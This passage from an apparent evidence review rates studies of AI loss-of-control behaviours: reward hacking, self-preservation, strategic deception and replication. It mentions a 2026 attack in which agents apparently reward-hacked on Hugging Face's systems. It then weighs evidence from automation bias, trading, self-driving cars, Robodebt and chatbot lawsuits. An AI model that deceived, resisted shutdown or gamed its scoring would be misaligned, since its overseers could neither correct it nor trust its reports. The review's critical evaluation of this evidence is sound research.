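| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal that happened to work in training) | 1 | weakly plausible | speculative to weakly plausible |
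| Persuasion | 2 | weakly plausible | speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how success is scored) | 2 | weakly plausible | speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting being shut down) | 2 | weakly plausible | speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (using knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 6 | weakly implausible | highly implausible to weakly plausible |
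| Strategic deception (creating false beliefs to get a result) | 7 | weakly plausible | weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. It doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely or that control is already being lost.

External validity was the most consistent weakness. None of the 25 assessments rated it "reasonable"; 24 gave it a caution and one rated it insufficient. For example, one study of self-preservation placed 16 models in invented crises where a harmful act was the only way to protect the model's goal. A model that chose the harmful act might have been trying to survive, or just solving the problem it was given. The two studies of replication reached opposite conclusions, and neither had a system copy itself and keep running through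 a realistic series of obstacles.

The verdict depends a lot on the method. Nearly 79 per cent of the ratings were "proceed with caution", and the rules turn mostly cautionary scores into a "weak" verdict, so a weak verdict was to be expected. The three raters all agreed on 60 per cent of scores. Their kappa was 0.24, which is only fair agreement, although kappa tends to be low when most ratings fall into one category. The studies were chosen partly for their influence, which probably favours striking, alarming results, so it is more telling that the evidence was rated no stronger than "weakly plausible".

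The models in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the conclusion about situational awareness in particular may no longer hold. The review also leaves out the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. That attack is arguably better evidence of reward hacking than either study in the review, because the agents were acting on real systems and nobody had designed the scenario to provoke the behaviour, though it was still far from an irreversible loss of control.

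#### Why better tests may not be possible

Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may never be able to achieve high external validity when studying the most dangerous properties. The most convincing test of whether an agent can copy itself across the internet and resist removal would be to let it try, but if it succeeded, the researchers would have caused the harm they were studying. They therefore have to use sealed environments, weaker models or isolated steps of the process, each of which makes the test less like real use. Waiting for incidents would not solve the problem, because in the worst cases people might not detect the event or be able to recover from it.

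This argument gives a reason for the lack of strong evidence, but it is not itself evidence for the claim. A sceptic could fairly object that it would let supporters of the claim dismiss any negative result, but researchers can still test the steps separately. If good tests kept finding that agents could not obtain computing power or keep a copy running, autonomous replication would become less plausible. One of the two replication studies found that models fell short on such steps, and the methodologically strongest study in the review had a negative result for situational awareness.

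### Slow harms measured at work

The best field evidence on slow harm from agents concerns software, because programmers adopted agents early and their tools record nearly everything they do. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared each of 518 open-source projects that had begun accepting code from agents with similar projects that had not yet adopted agents or never did, and tracked the effects for six months.

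After projects adopted AI agents, warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by about 18 per cent, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by about 39 per cent. The evidence is firmer for the 401 projects where agents were the first AI tool. In the other 117, the rise in warnings could be due to chance, and the code was already becoming more complex than expected two months before they adopted agents. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such early differences are a concern.

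An earlier study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), examined Cursor when it was mainly an assistant inside a code editor. It found similar increases, of 30 per cent in warnings and 41 per cent in complexity, according to the summary in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026). The 2025 paper itself reports that most of the new warnings concerned style and ease of maintenance, though security warnings also rose. The two studies support each other, but they are not fully independent because they share authors (He and Vasilescu) and use similar methods.

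These are measured effects on proxies. Complex code is harder to maintain and may well cause more outages later, but neither study counted outages, and six months might have been too short for an increase to appear.

Oversight has also changed at the company that He and colleagues studied, which in June 2025 set its engineers a target of doubling their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of code changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent of changes, and the number of changes per human reviewer doubled.

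It is unclear whether this did any damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers can reverse only the mistakes they have found, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The fall in human review is also a trend at one enthusiastic company, with no comparison company that did not use AI. It shows that people checked less of the code, but not whether automated reviewers made up for it.

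#### Jobs and skills

The strongest study of a market effect concerns an assistant, GitHub Copilot, which suggested code to programmers as they typed. Raymond and Dillon looked at 5,414 firms that might buy it. Large firms tend to buy new software when an existing contract comes up for review, and these review dates had been set before Copilot existed. Raymond and Dillon could therefore compare firms with early reviews to firms still waiting for theirs, as in a staggered roll-out that occurred naturally.

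In one study, among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, quarterly hiring of technical staff was 29 per cent lower after a year. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent, but the firms did not lay off more people. Incident reports would not record this, because people who aren't hired seldom know why. This may or may not count as harm, since the applicants may have found work elsewhere and the study cannot show the effect on overall employment. Agents that do whole tasks could have a larger effect, but that is a guess until someone repeats the study for them.

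The evidence on skills comes mainly from experiments. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. A random half used an agent that edited their code, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only general snippets. The agent's users finished more of the task, and faster. They scored much lower on questions about how their own code worked, but still preferred the agent.

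This is good evidence that people understand less of the code an agent writes for them, at least within an hour or two, but not that they lose skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes why effects on learning are hard to measure in general. Controlled studies can measure whether people learn, but not at the scale on which they now use AI, and usage data at that scale don't show whether anyone is learning. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

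#### What people expect

Many published figures on slow harms are based on expectations. La Malfa and colleagues report that 21 per cent of their risk scenarios for AI agents at work involve the erosion of workers' abilities, mostly the ability to question and check what an agent produces. A language model wrote all 8,356 scenarios from descriptions of job tasks and a prompt that told it which kinds of risk to consider. Forty-five workers rated 450 of them for plausibility, with an average score of 4 out of 5. The 21 per cent is a share of these imagined cases and doesn't measure how many workers are losing skills. The ratings are useful for choosing what to study.

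Workers' reports about their own experience are closer to measurement. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time and found that they consistently felt productive while their experience of the work got worse, with less unbroken concentration and more mental strain. Only they can report how the work feels, but their sense of being productive could be wrong, and logs can check part of it. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, combined two years of logs from 800 developers with a survey of 62 professionals. The logs show that AI users wrote far more code and also deleted far more, so counting only the code written would overestimate how much of it lasted.

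An employer could measure loss of skill directly by testing staff once a year on the same kind of task without the agent. The tests would cover offices that adopt the agent at different times and begin before each office adopts it. They would have to start soon, while some offices still don't have it.

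## What evidence from older automation and chatbots shows

People who argue about AI agents often borrow evidence from fields where automation is older or better documented. These include human supervision of automated systems, algorithmic trading, self-driving cars, automated government decisions and chatbots. Some of this evidence is reassuring.

### People supervising automation

Companies that deploy agents often rely on a person to approve risky actions. A common objection is that people stop checking a system that is usually right. Psychologists call this automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. It leads to errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when someone follows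 the system's wrong advice.

In a 1992 flight simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75 per cent shut down that engine, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 papers in 2012 and judged automation bias "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields", as quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. In the clinical studies they pooled, wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. Romeo and Conti (*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, 2025) reviewed 35 newer studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explaining an AI system's advice often makes people more comfortable with it without making their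 decisions more accurate. They find it more promising to get people to check the advice themselves. They included only studies of over-reliance, so their review is a better guide to its causes than to how common it is.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest measurement of automation bias in medicine. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

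The effect is large, but 30 per cent of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, a far higher share than in systems in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time with good advice and 20 per cent of the time with bad advice will be right 62 per cent of the time overall if 30 per cent of the advice is bad, and about 79 per cent if only 2 per cent is bad. The second figure could be lower in practice, because people may check a more accurate system less.

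The problem may not be specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI system or a human expert.

An automated system can also mislead people by failing to raise an alert. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They typically caught 71 per cent of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without it, but only 39 per cent when they worked with it.

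Training does not necessarily solve the problem. In a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those offered ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors reasoned less accurately, even though consulting ChatGPT was optional. About 70 per cent of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped.

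People can still do better with AI than without it. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method. The rate of cancers found between screenings was no worse. Sánchez notes that this kind of evidence comes from large trials, while the studies of harm are mostly small or have weak designs. But researchers usually plan trials to detect benefits, so the difference may partly reflect what they chose to look for.

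Some failures are invisible to the person supervising the system. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who sees one alert at a time cannot work out those figures.

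#### Cars, cockpits and missiles

Over-reliance on automation can lead to accidents outside experiments too. Tesla's Autopilot can steer and brake, but the driver has to stay attentive. Shortly before Autopilot's first fatal US crash in 2016, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote that he had become so comfortable with the system that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails or calls.

Kahn and colleagues report that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. NHTSA concluded that the design of Tesla's Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger alerts, and four months later NHTSA opened a new investigation that covered the update. The crash records are good evidence that inattentive drivers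 have died, but they do not show whether Autopilot causes more deaths than it prevents.

Highly trained people have similar problems. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall among many other warnings. The crash raised concern that pilots who seldom fly by hand lose the skills they need in an emergency.

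The two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had not properly explained the new flight-control software to the pilots, and they did not respond to its malfunction as the company had assumed. Excessive trust in the software was not the cause. Kahn and colleagues accept that automation has made flying safer overall.

Their third example is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which twice misidentified coalition aircraft in Iraq in 2003, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system needed an operator to confirm the target before it could fire, and the operator did. The Army had made automatic operation the default and trained its operators through rote drills.

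Requiring a person to make the decision does not guarantee a better one, particularly under extreme stress. The Navy gives the crews of its similar AEGIS system more responsibility for decisions, yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

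#### The colonoscopy study

Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to notice mistakes. The study usually cited for this is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool in late 2021 that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and then used it only on some days.

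The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The fall was probably not due to chance, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

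The study was not randomised, so other changes that winter could have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colon cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382, including those with AI, in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that a heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months.

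Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) points out in a critique, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the colonoscope, which can strongly affect how much they find. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to drop back towards the average.

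The result is harder to interpret because examinations with AI in the second period had a detection rate of 25.3 per cent, also below the original 28.4 per cent. If only the doctors' skill had changed, the loss would have had to outweigh the tool's benefit. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both rates, and the difference between 25.3 and 28.4 per cent could also be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because they compared it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

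A newer trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. The figures are the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
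|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI. The two studies' results are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. They may have looked less carefully on days without it, a habit that could disappear once the tool was removed. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss, since some of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase.

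Sánchez seems right to class the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single or weakly designed study that needs further testing. The result is a good reason to test doctors' unaided performance regularly, but it does not show that using AI permanently erodes their skills.

### Trading algorithms

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the standard example of automated systems doing damage before anyone can intervene. American share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly.

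The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two main US market regulators, published their explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. That afternoon a large investor started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts linked to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to account for 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. In a nervous market, this simple rule created a feedback loop:

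1. The program sold contracts, and some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long.
2. These firms soon sold the contracts again, often to one another.
3. The reselling raised the trading volume, although few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.
4. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The investor's program finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours. The disruption also spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices.

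In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined the role of high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash. They used records that linked every trade in the futures contract to an account, for that day and the three days before. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made the price swings worse.

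Even with such detailed records, the official account was incomplete. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with manipulating the same market by placing large orders he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after an incomplete software update. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician failed to install new trading software on one of eight servers. On that server, a setting in the new software activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function kept sending orders to the market without registering that earlier ones had gone through. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system made about 4 million trades in roughly 45 minutes.

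Human supervision made the loss larger. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. After trading went wrong, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too.

Both events show that software following fixed rules can cause enormous losses within minutes, even when it cannot plan. They also show the value of automatic limits. The five-second pause helped stop the fall in the futures market, while Knight had no adequate control to stop its orders.

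### Self-driving cars

People cite self-driving cars as evidence both that autonomous machines kill and that they are safer than humans. In 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system like Autopilot, was active at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

The resulting public data are much more complete than press reports, but they do not include miles driven. Companies also differ in how quickly and fully they learn about crashes, because only some cars send data to the manufacturer automatically.

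Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used it in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They compared Waymo's crashes per mile, with no human driver in the car, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had:

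- 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians
- 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, and the same reduction for motorcyclists
- 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections
- 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death

These differences are large, but the last figure is the least precise because crashes with serious injuries are rare. The true reduction could plausibly be as low as about 40 per cent.

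The researchers worked for Waymo, which is a reason for caution, although others can check the crash reports and mileage. The figures for human drivers are partly estimates, because the researchers had to adjust for crashes that people did not report to the police. The results apply to Waymo's system on the roads where it operates, and they are weak evidence about other companies or about driving in heavy snow. The mileage was also too low to compare death rates reliably.

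A study of insurance claims avoids some of the problems with police reports. Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles. They found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than they would expect from human drivers.

A system with a good average safety record can still fail dangerously. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, behaviour that would not appear in crash statistics unless a car hit a child.

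This field provides good evidence that more autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm. Supporting such a conclusion requires tens of millions of miles, a reasonable human comparison and crash reports that the company must legally file.

### Automated public decisions

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a common example of automation applying a bad rule to a very large number of people. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Entitlement depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's records generally gave income for a longer period. The scheme spread that income evenly across the period and could treat any difference from the person's own reports as a debt.

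Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while receiving benefits. Averaging would assign $1,000 to every fortnight of the year, including those when they had no work. The scheme could then demand that they repay benefits from the second half of the year unless they found evidence, such as old payslips, to disprove the debt.

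In 2021, the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, which it agreed to repay. In September 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel witnesses to testify, reported in July 2023. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that government lawyers warned in 2014 that the proposed use of averaging was unlawful without new legislation, but that the proposal to cabinet left this out. She also found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects this finding.

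The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Holmes was confident that there had been other such tragedies.

In Robodebt, automation let the government send out huge numbers of claims at low cost and with little human review. But the software carried out the policy as intended, and people chose that policy, ignored warnings and defended it for years. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence about badly supervised automation in government, but it provides little evidence about systems that depart from their instructions.

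Britain's Post Office scandal is closer to automation bias. According to Kahn and colleagues, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. Those responsible for the prosecutions accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence of errors, and so believed that hundreds of people had turned to theft and fraud.

Evidence from public administration still comes mainly from such inquiries. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* notes that, until recently, research on automation bias came from other fields, including aviation, healthcare, bail decisions and the military. Inquiries can establish in detail who knew what, but they examine schemes that have gone badly wrong, so they cannot show how automated decisions usually turn out.

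### Chatbots

Lawsuits over chatbots involve some of the most serious harms cited in arguments about AI, but their central claims are mostly unproven. The cases concern text that a person acted on or that allegedly changed the person's beliefs.

In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over his suicide. She alleged that the product had made him dependent on a chatbot and contributed to his death. It is established that he had exchanged intimate messages with the chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the decision was not a finding that the chatbot caused his death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court will not decide that question.

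The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and argues that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A court can check the chat logs to see what the messages contained. It is much harder to determine whether he would have lived without them, and the court can decide that only on the balance of the evidence.

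Other cases concern delusions. Seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 involve four suicides and three people who say ChatGPT caused them severe psychological harm. One of the three, Allan Brooks, says that weeks of conversation convinced him he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. His account and the chat messages are evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a false belief. They do not show how often this happens, or how many of those affected would have developed delusions anyway.

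In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures describe the people using ChatGPT and do not measure harm it caused. Many people who are already in distress turn to a chatbot, and some may benefit from it.

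Experiments can come closer to showing causes, although researchers cannot ethically use suicide as an endpoint. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. At the end, people who had used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

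There is strong evidence that chatbots have sent dangerous messages to vulnerable people, some of whom later died, but much weaker evidence about how many of those deaths the messages caused.

### The records behind the evidence

The older fields have records that agents mostly lack. Even the outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

| Field | Known exposure | Compulsory reporting | Independent investigators | Long follow-up |
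|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | yes, flights and miles | yes, for accidents and serious incidents | yes, national accident investigators | decades |
| AI in medicine | often, patients or procedures | partly | partly, through trials and outside evaluations | months to a few years |
| Trading | yes, records of orders and trades | yes | yes, financial regulators | years |
| Self-driving cars | partly, miles from some companies | yes, for certain crashes | yes, safety regulators | several years, but few deaths to compare |
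| Robodebt | yes, people and debts | no | yes, courts and a Royal Commission | years, mostly after the event |
| Chatbots | partly, companies' user numbers | very limited | courts, case by case | short |
| AI agents | samples only | only for very serious cases | rarely, and mostly by invitation | about two years |

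## When evidence from another field supports a claim about agents

The older fields have better records, so people often use evidence from them to fill gaps in the evidence on agents. How well this works depends on the claim. For example, the 2012 trading failure at Knight Capital is excellent evidence for some claims about automation and nearly useless for others.

### Four uses of a borrowed case

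A writer could use Knight Capital in any of these ways:

| Use | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrate a claim | Software can do damage faster than people can react | An accurate account of the case, and support for the claim from somewhere else |
| Suggest a hypothesis | Companies that update their agents on only some machines may have similar failures | A plausible link to agents, followed by a test on agents |
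| Prove that a mechanism exists | Staff who try to stop an automated system can make the damage worse | One case whose causes are well established |
| Estimate how often harm occurs | Automated systems often cause losses like this | A complete or representative set of cases, the amount of use behind them, and similar conditions |

A hand-picked case can illustrate a claim or suggest a hypothesis. It can also prove that a mechanism exists, because that takes only one example, however it was found. At Knight, staff removed the new software from the servers where it was working, which activated the faulty function on those servers too.

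An estimate of how often failures happen depends on how the cases were chosen. Knight Capital's faulty software update is famous because the firm lost so much money, and nobody wrote case studies of the trading firms whose updates went smoothly. Adding more disasters chosen for the same reason would not improve the estimate.

### The transfer argument

Even a sound estimate of how often trading software fails is only about trading software. Applying it to agents requires an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

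1. In the old field, feature F led to harm H through mechanism M.
2. AI agents have F.
3. M works the same way for agents.
4. Nothing new about agents, or about how people use them, offsets the effect.
5. Therefore, agents will cause H.

Writers often support only the claim about the old field, because they can cite an inquiry or a published study for it. But doubts about the other premises add up. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41 per cent sure that all are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If one is false, agents might still cause the harm in some other way, but evidence from the old field would not be a reason to think so.

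Agents can cause the same harm as an older technology if the mechanism behind it sometimes works in agents and nothing reliably blocks it. To conclude that they will cause the harm as often as the older technology did, we would also need to know that the mechanism is equally strong in agents and that the conditions of use are similar.

### Comparing mechanisms

Showing that the mechanism works the same way for agents is usually the hardest part. The philosopher Daniel Steel studied this kind of inference in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), mostly in biology and social science. The simplest approach is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that this approach makes the inference easiest when people know least, because they are then aware of fewer differences.

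Steel instead proposes comparing the mechanisms step by step. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Researchers could not ethically test aflatoxin on people, so they compared how each species processes it. They found that mice detoxify it very effectively at a stage where rats and humans do not, which made rats the better model for humans.

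Researchers can compare only the steps where a difference is most likely, ideally including a late step that every route to the harm must pass through. If the cause still has its expected effect at that late step, any earlier differences did not block it.

This method faces a problem that Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers need evidence about agents to show that agents are similar enough to the older technology, but if they had enough of that evidence, they would not need evidence from the older technology. Steel answers that partial evidence can be enough, as it was for aflatoxin.

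*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) argues that this answer works better for explaining an effect that has already appeared than for predicting a new one. Bed nets prevent malaria only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. In a region where nobody has received a net, no statistics can show how many people will hang one. Similarly, a hospital that has never used an agent has no data on how carefully its staff would check the agent's work.

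Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, for example by checking whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes. Researchers can also ask people what they would do with a net. The answers may be wrong, because people can be overconfident or have a reason to mislead, but asking is better than hoping the two places are alike.

### Supporting factors

A cause also needs the right circumstances to have its effect. *Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright, 2012) describes how smaller classes improved reading in Tennessee but not in California. California cut class sizes quickly across the state, so it had to hire less experienced teachers and take rooms away from other activities. The success in Tennessee did not establish that the policy would work in California. *Knowing what we are talking about* (Cartwright, 2013) argues that such a conclusion also requires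 that the policy can play the same causal role in both places and that all the factors it needs are present in the new one.

Disasters also depend on supporting factors. The loss at Knight required an old function still on a server, a direct connection to the market and the lack of an adequate limit on orders. An agent that runs equally outdated software but can spend at most $100 could not cause a comparable loss.

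How broadly someone describes the cause also matters. A nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu gave mothers food or money, along with education, and children ate better. The same programme failed in Bangladesh, where mothers-in-law controlled the household's food. Hardie and Cartwright argue that planners should have described the first success as helping whoever was in charge of the household. Similarly, "pilots trust autopilots" is too narrow to apply to agents, and "technology fails" is too broad to predict anything. "People check a system less carefully when it is nearly always right" is specific enough to test and could apply to both autopilots and agents.

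Hardie and Cartwright also recommend a premortem, which means imagining that a plan has failed and asking how. Someone who expects users to approve dangerous actions could imagine that this turned out to be wrong and look for possible reasons, such as the software blocking the worst commands before users saw them.

### Marking down indirect evidence

For decades, medical guideline panels have had to use studies that do not quite match their question. Many panels use a system called GRADE to rate their certainty in a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) explains how panels should account for a mismatch. A panel compares the people, treatment, alternative and outcome in the studies with those in its question. If a difference is likely to change the size of the effect substantially, the panel lowers its rating by one level, or sometimes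 two.

Panels most often lower a rating by two levels when a study measured a proxy. For example, they might lower it by one level when a study uses bone density to predict fractures, but by two when it uses calcium and phosphate levels, which are a much weaker guide. They seldom lower it because the patients were different, since a treatment's relative effect tends to be similar across groups. That similarity was found in medicine, and there is no comparable body of experience with software.

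Under GRADE, reviewers can rely more readily on evidence from other patients for a drug's harms than for its benefits. One review team examined whether mechanical heart valves, which require long-term blood thinners, cause more bleeding in dialysis patients. The direct evidence was very weak. In five trials on other patients, people taking warfarin, a blood thinner, bled about three times as often as those on a placebo. After lowering the rating for the difference in patients, the team still had moderate certainty that the valves increase bleeding.

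This leniency doesn't apply to comparisons between a trading program and a language-model agent, because they are different kinds of software. But a person supervising an agent is much like a person supervising an autopilot, so evidence from other fields should usually be more reliable when it is about how people behave than when it is about how software behaves.

Evidence can also become less direct as the world changes. Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibodies reduced deaths from covid-19. After the Omicron variant spread, laboratory tests showed that the antibodies were much less effective against it. Without waiting for new trials, a guideline panel strongly recommended against using them. Similarly, an AI model's safety record could be a poor guide to the safety of its successor.

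Guyatt and colleagues also warn against ignoring indirect evidence, since even very uncertain evidence is better than none. They cite a study of recommendations labelled "expert opinion", which found that most were in fact based on indirect evidence. It would be a similar mistake to say there is "no evidence" about a risk from agents because nobody has studied it in agents.

### People who approve agents' actions

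Automation bias is a good first test of whether evidence from other fields applies to agents. In cockpits and clinics, people often accepted wrong advice from automated systems. Like those systems, agents are right much of the time, so people who approve their actions may stop checking them properly and let harmful ones through.

Wang and colleagues point out that earlier research on supervising automation from a distance concerned "trained operators of fixed-function automation". Ordinary users who give an agent an open-ended task are in a different position. The main differences are:

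| | Older studies | Claim about agents |
|---|---|---|
| People | mostly trained operators, such as pilots and radiologists | programmers, office workers and people at home |
| System | usually does one fixed task | takes on open-ended tasks |
| The person's role | accepts or rejects advice | approves an action that the agent will then carry out |
| Outcome | mostly wrong answers in an experiment | deleted data, lost money or exposed information |

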